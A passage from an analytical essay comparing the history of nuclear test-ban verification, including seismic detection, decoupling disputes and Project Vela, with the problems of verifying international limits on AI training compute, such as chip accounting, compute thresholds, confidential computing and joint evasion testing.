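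The test-ban record fits the loop only in part. Soviet secrecy kept American doubts alive, but the Americans still cut their demand from about twenty inspections a year in 1960 to seven in early 1963. Daley opens his article with the gap between those seven and the three that Khrushchev offered, and calls both numbers political judgments. (The Americans also wanted seven unmanned stations, and the Soviets offered three.) But the American figure for inspections was partly technical, because it fell mainly as estimates of Soviet earthquakes fell.

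The dispute over the 150 kt cap fits much better. The Soviet Union had not yet shared data on its test sites, so estimates of its yields were uncertain, and the Reagan administration accused it of cheating and asked for a more intrusive verification method. If the loop had held, the Soviet Union would have refused, but Gorbachev's government let Americans drill beside its bombs. One case in which a change of policy broke the loop is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that fear of spying need not keep growing and that a government can decide to accept the risk.

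### Comparing the parts of the problem

The two verification problems have several parts in common:

| Part of the problem | Test ban | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence visible from outside | Seismic waves | The size, power use and heat of data centres |
| Innocent activity that looks similar | Earthquakes and mine blasts | Permitted training, and the everyday running of models |
| The limit | Magnitude 4.75, in the US proposal of 1960 | A compute threshold |
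| A way to cheat | A muffled test in a cavity | Computing that a state does not declare |
| Access | Inspections and sealed stations | Visits to data centres, and records from the chips |
| Research | Project Vela | Proposed work on secure hardware and private checks |

#### Signals and look-alikes

The comparison is weakest on evidence gathered from outside the inspected state. An underground test shakes the ground whether or not the tester cooperates, and a station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 event in China from hundreds of kilometres away. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can see a large data centre, but Harack and colleagues point out that the same chips can do almost any computation, so the size of the building does not show whether its owner is breaking a rule. They conclude that monitoring from outside can only support checks in which the inspected state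 cooperates.

Independent experts would have much less evidence for checking an AI agreement than seismologists had for the test ban. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap on test yields, Sykes and Cifuentes could check the charge with surface waves recorded outside the country. A university researcher could not check an accusation about a training run in this way.

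Seismic records also last, so analysts in 2026 could search them for an event from 2020. Computers leave such a record only if their operator keeps one, and the operator could change it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a substitute that uses cryptographic commitments. While the chips are working, trusted hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the data and passes it to the other side. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data later, the two will no longer match. Inspectors can then have the original data brought to a jointly overseen data centre, check it against the fingerprint, and analyse it with a program that both sides have examined, so that only the program's answer leaves the building. This could work well for chips that carry the hardware, but it gives no information about chips that don't.

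Telling forbidden AI activity from permitted activity is also harder than telling explosions from earthquakes, which have different physical sources. A forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in its size or in being undeclared. The problem is closer to telling nuclear explosions from chemical ones, which analysts cannot do from seismic waves alone.

Egan says early research can distinguish training a model from running one by how hard the chips are working and how much energy they use. Harack and colleagues caution that sorting computing jobs by type is very difficult even with good data and an operator who is hiding nothing. In 1958 seismologists had a similarly promising way to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction of the first jolt, but it turned out to be unreliable for weak events.

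*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more basic difference. Nuclear verification uses physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no accepted method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. The description of nuclear verification fits modern seismology, but in 1959 Soviet and American scientists could not agree whether the Blanca explosion had a magnitude of 4.8 or 5.1, and agreed standards came only after years of research. The difference matters most for agreements about what a model can do, and less for limits on chips, because counting chips is also a physical measurement.

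#### The threshold

A magnitude limit and a compute threshold are both proxies for what governments care about. The same magnitude meant a different yield in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, but once seismologists had measured explosions at each site, they could correct for the difference, and the correction stayed valid because the rock did not change.

The relationship between computation and capability does change. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years a developer needs only an eighth as much, and a threshold set at the original amount misses the models it was meant to cover. Governments would have to lower the threshold to an eighth of its original level, which would bring many more ordinary projects under the rule. Daley adds that developers can now give a finished model some new abilities by letting it compute for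 longer on each question, without a new training run.

In 1960 the Americans proposed to lower the test-ban threshold as joint research improved detection, so a delay would have given them a stricter ban. A compute threshold, by contrast, gets weaker each year that nobody revises it.

A developer could evade a threshold by splitting a large run into many jobs, each below the limit. Harack and colleagues reply that inspectors would need to check only a random sample of small jobs. If someone split a run into a thousand jobs and inspectors examined one job in a hundred, the chance that they would examine none of the thousand is about 1 in 23,000. Inspectors would still have to recognise that a job was part of a larger run, and sampling works only on computers that the state has declared.

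#### Undeclared computing

A state could use a hidden cavity or a hidden data centre to do something forbidden out of monitors' sight, but monitors would search for the two differently. A cavity weakens a test's seismic signal by an amount that physicists can calculate and measure. Undeclared computing is mainly an accounting problem, because a large run needs many chips and only a few companies design and make them, whereas digging a cavity has no comparable bottleneck. According to Fist, Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those.

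Fist estimates that the world has around 20 million AI chips, and that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they are all where they should be. The IAEA carries out some 3,000 inspections a year. Fist does not explain in the interview how he reached the 10,000 figure. If each inspection checked one chip chosen at random, 10,000 inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat who had moved about 4,600 chips.

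Such checks can find chips that have left their declared places, but not chips that nobody declared. Egan thinks a lot of computing power is already untracked. The IAEA had the same weakness in Iraq, where inspectors watched declared sites while weapons work went on elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a limited chip supply inspectors can account for, the less remains for secret use, but secret chip production would make that calculation wrong.

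Engineers can test claims about hidden computing more easily than physicists could test decoupling. Physicists needed a nuclear explosion to settle the decoupling factor, whereas a team can try to deceive a monitoring system in an ordinary data centre without breaking any treaty.

#### Inspections and secrets

The Soviet Union worried about what test-ban inspectors might see on the way to a suspicious event, which would usually have been in an empty area. AI inspectors would visit the sites that hold the secrets. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes. Openness and security therefore conflict more sharply than they did in 1963.

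Negotiators in both fields have tried to let inspectors see only what they need. Khrushchev's request for screened aircraft windows was a simple attempt. Fist cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which the United States and the Soviet Union developed an X-ray scanner that measured the diameter of missiles leaving a Soviet factory. The diameter was enough to identify a banned type without exposing the rest of the design. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept.

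Engineers can already do some of this for AI. Harack reports a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected a program together, then ran it on data they kept private from each other. The trial used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

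#### Research

Project Vela is the precedent that most directly supports a request for money for AI verification. Later monitoring depended on the stations and test data that it paid for, and Fist believes that fewer than 50 people are working on the engineering of AI verification. Vela also shows the danger of starting late, because the best method of telling explosions from earthquakes was not ready for the 1963 talks. This supports Egan's advice to build the tools before governments agree on what to regulate. But the seismologists' success did not bring about a total ban, and governments could also object to an AI agreement for other reasons, even if a well-funded programme solved the verification problem.

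### Speed, stakes and motives

Seismologists had far more time than AI verifiers are likely to have. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades on the system that the 1996 treaty adopted. Fist says that designers must settle an AI chip's design about a year before production starts, and that new chips take at least another year to make up most of the world's computing power. A monitoring feature that was ready today would therefore take about two years or more to spread. He also says that many people at the leading AI companies expect systems that can design their own successors within 18 months. On that timeline, any early agreement would have to rely on existing chips and human inspectors. If those systems arrive a decade later than expected, as technology often does, there would be time for something closer to the test-ban model.

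It is also unclear how much a missed violation would matter. A secret one-kiloton test might improve a warhead, but the other side would keep its arsenal. If one undeclared training run could give a state a lasting lead, missing it would be much worse, and governments would reasonably ask for more certainty. But a missed training run could also matter less than a missed test, because a trained model is not yet a weapon and rivals may catch up within months. Daley does not claim to know which is true. He says that a state that expects a lasting lead has little reason to join his agreement, so better monitoring would not help.

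The timing of detection also matters more for AI agreements. Detecting a secret nuclear test is still useful after the fact, because the cheat may need several more tests to finish a weapon. Daley points out that finding a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. Suppose monitors have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing an undeclared run that lasts twelve weeks. They would notice it before it ended about 72 per cent of the time. If governments needed four weeks to respond, the chance of noticing it in time would fall to about 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a standard that specified only the overall chance of detection would miss the difference.

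Governments carried out nuclear tests, but private companies do most AI work. An AI treaty would therefore be harder to apply, because states would have to bind laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers that have their own secrets to protect. But verification tools for AI may have a commercial market, which seismographs lacked. Harack expects companies to want ways to prove to customers and regulators that their systems follow the rules, and such tools could be in use before any treaty needs them.

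### What the sceptics got right

People who want AI agreements tend to use the test-ban story as a warning about obstruction, but it also warns against dismissing technical objections because of who raises them. In 1959 the Soviet delegates correctly saw that Latter opposed a ban, but they were wrong about the physics of decoupling. Supporters of a compute threshold could make the same mistake if they assume that every proposed evasion is a delaying tactic, and winning the argument would not stop a real evasion from working.

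Sceptics usually overestimated how much evasion could hide. Latter predicted that decoupling could reduce a test's seismic signal by a factor of 300, but the Sterling test measured a factor of about 70, and the cavities needed to hide the largest tests were never practical. For AI as well, whether a method of evasion works at all is a separate question from how large a run it could hide, what it would cost and what other traces it would leave. Showing only that a method works is a reason for more work, which may or may not turn up a reason against a treaty.

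Harack and colleagues deal with this by conceding some of the sceptics' points. They assume that spreading a run over many sites works well, and look for a scheme that would still work. This protects the scheme if evasion turns out to be easier than expected, but it requires monitoring many more data centres. The negotiators of 1959 could not have done the same, because seismic detection depended on the strength of a signal that decoupling weakened. If they had assumed a decoupling factor of 300, no seismic network would have been good enough. Records taken directly from chips do not have that weakness, but they can be collected only from chips that are known about.

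### The proposed remedies

Daley doubts that anything could stop the loop he describes. To slow it, he essentially proposes making the standard explicit, jointly testing claimed evasions, and publishing how uncertain the results are. The test ban offers some evidence on each remedy.

Setting a standard in advance has worked once, when the Soviet Union accepted the yield measurements that the Reagan administration asked for and the Senate then approved the cap on tests. But the Reagan administration had dropped the looser standard that the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted. A standard is less likely to be dropped once both sides have put it into a ratified treaty than while it is only one administration's opinion. In 1958, neither government had set a standard, so the experts could describe what a network could do but not whether that was enough.

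For AI, a useful standard would have to state how large an undeclared run the monitors must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how quickly. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, and that negotiators can adjust the level of certainty by combining methods or covering more of the hardware. If a flawless system covered 80 per cent of a state's computing, they observe, whether the other 20 per cent was tolerable would depend on the treaty's purpose.

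The parties would also need a rule for changing the standard. Algorithms will keep improving, so governments will have good reasons to lower a compute threshold, and each revision will look to the other side like an unfair change to the terms. The parties could agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a revision, who judges it and how often they meet to do so. The joint research programme in the 1960 proposal was a first step toward such a rule, but the two sides could not start it because they disagreed about safeguards for the test explosions.

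Joint testing did more to resolve test-ban disputes than joint argument did. The scientists who argued over the Nevada records in 1959 divided by nationality, whereas the joint measurements of 1988 helped end the dispute about Soviet yields. Separate testing helped less because the Soviet Union did not share the details of its own decoupling experiments.

Daley wants the parties to agree first on what kind of cheating to test against, disclose who is paying for the work, and have independent teams repeat it. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides handle the sensitive parts, publishing its conclusions but keeping the methods of evasion secret. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could begin by checking each other in a shared data centre.

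Joint tests are limited because no government will show a rival its best methods of deception, so a sceptic can always argue that a real cheat would do better than the test team. Sceptics could say the same after Sterling, but the test still changed the debate. Anyone who then claimed a decoupling factor of 300 had to explain why a nuclear explosion in a real cavity had given 72. A good joint test would shift the burden of proof in a similar way without ending the argument.

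Publishing uncertainty ranges might have helped most in 1959. The Berkner panel was frank about its ignorance in a secret report, while the public debate was about Latter's estimate that decoupling could reduce a test's seismic signal 300-fold. Overconfidence about detection has also done damage. The CTBTO's 2025 claim that it could detect any test anywhere was easy for Yeaw to attack.

People can still quote only the end of a range that suits them. The experts' 1988 range of 1 to 10 kt also mixed disagreements about seismology with disagreements about acceptable risk. An AI panel would do better to report only the technical range, for example for the chance of detecting a training run of a given size, and let governments decide what chance is acceptable. Legislators also need someone to explain the numbers to them, and the Senate largely lacked that help in 1999.

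Egan adds that experts from other countries should take part, because a finding by one rival about the other persuades few people. NORSAR's report on the 2020 event is a small example. It found the evidence insufficient, which disappointed both sides and made the report more useful than either government's statement.

### The opening in 2026

Interest in these questions grew quickly in 2026. In July an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for tools to deliberately slow or steer AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an advocacy post, supports that call and asks governments to back the work, citing nuclear verification as proof that rivals can cooperate without trust. Fist says that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all expressed support for having the option of a global slowdown, but that none has made a commitment. The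 UN's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on verifying advanced AI in 2025. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief does not represent the UN's official position.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Egan sees this as an opening for work on verification, and Fist attributes the talks largely to shared alarm about criminals or terrorists obtaining AI models capable of cyberattacks. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

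Neither announcement set a compute threshold or a verification standard. An incident channel needs much less checking than a limit on training, because a state that reports an accident is volunteering the information. If the talks move on to limits, the two governments will need to agree on what to ask their experts. The American and Soviet governments skipped this step in 1958, and within five months of the experts' report they were arguing about what it meant.
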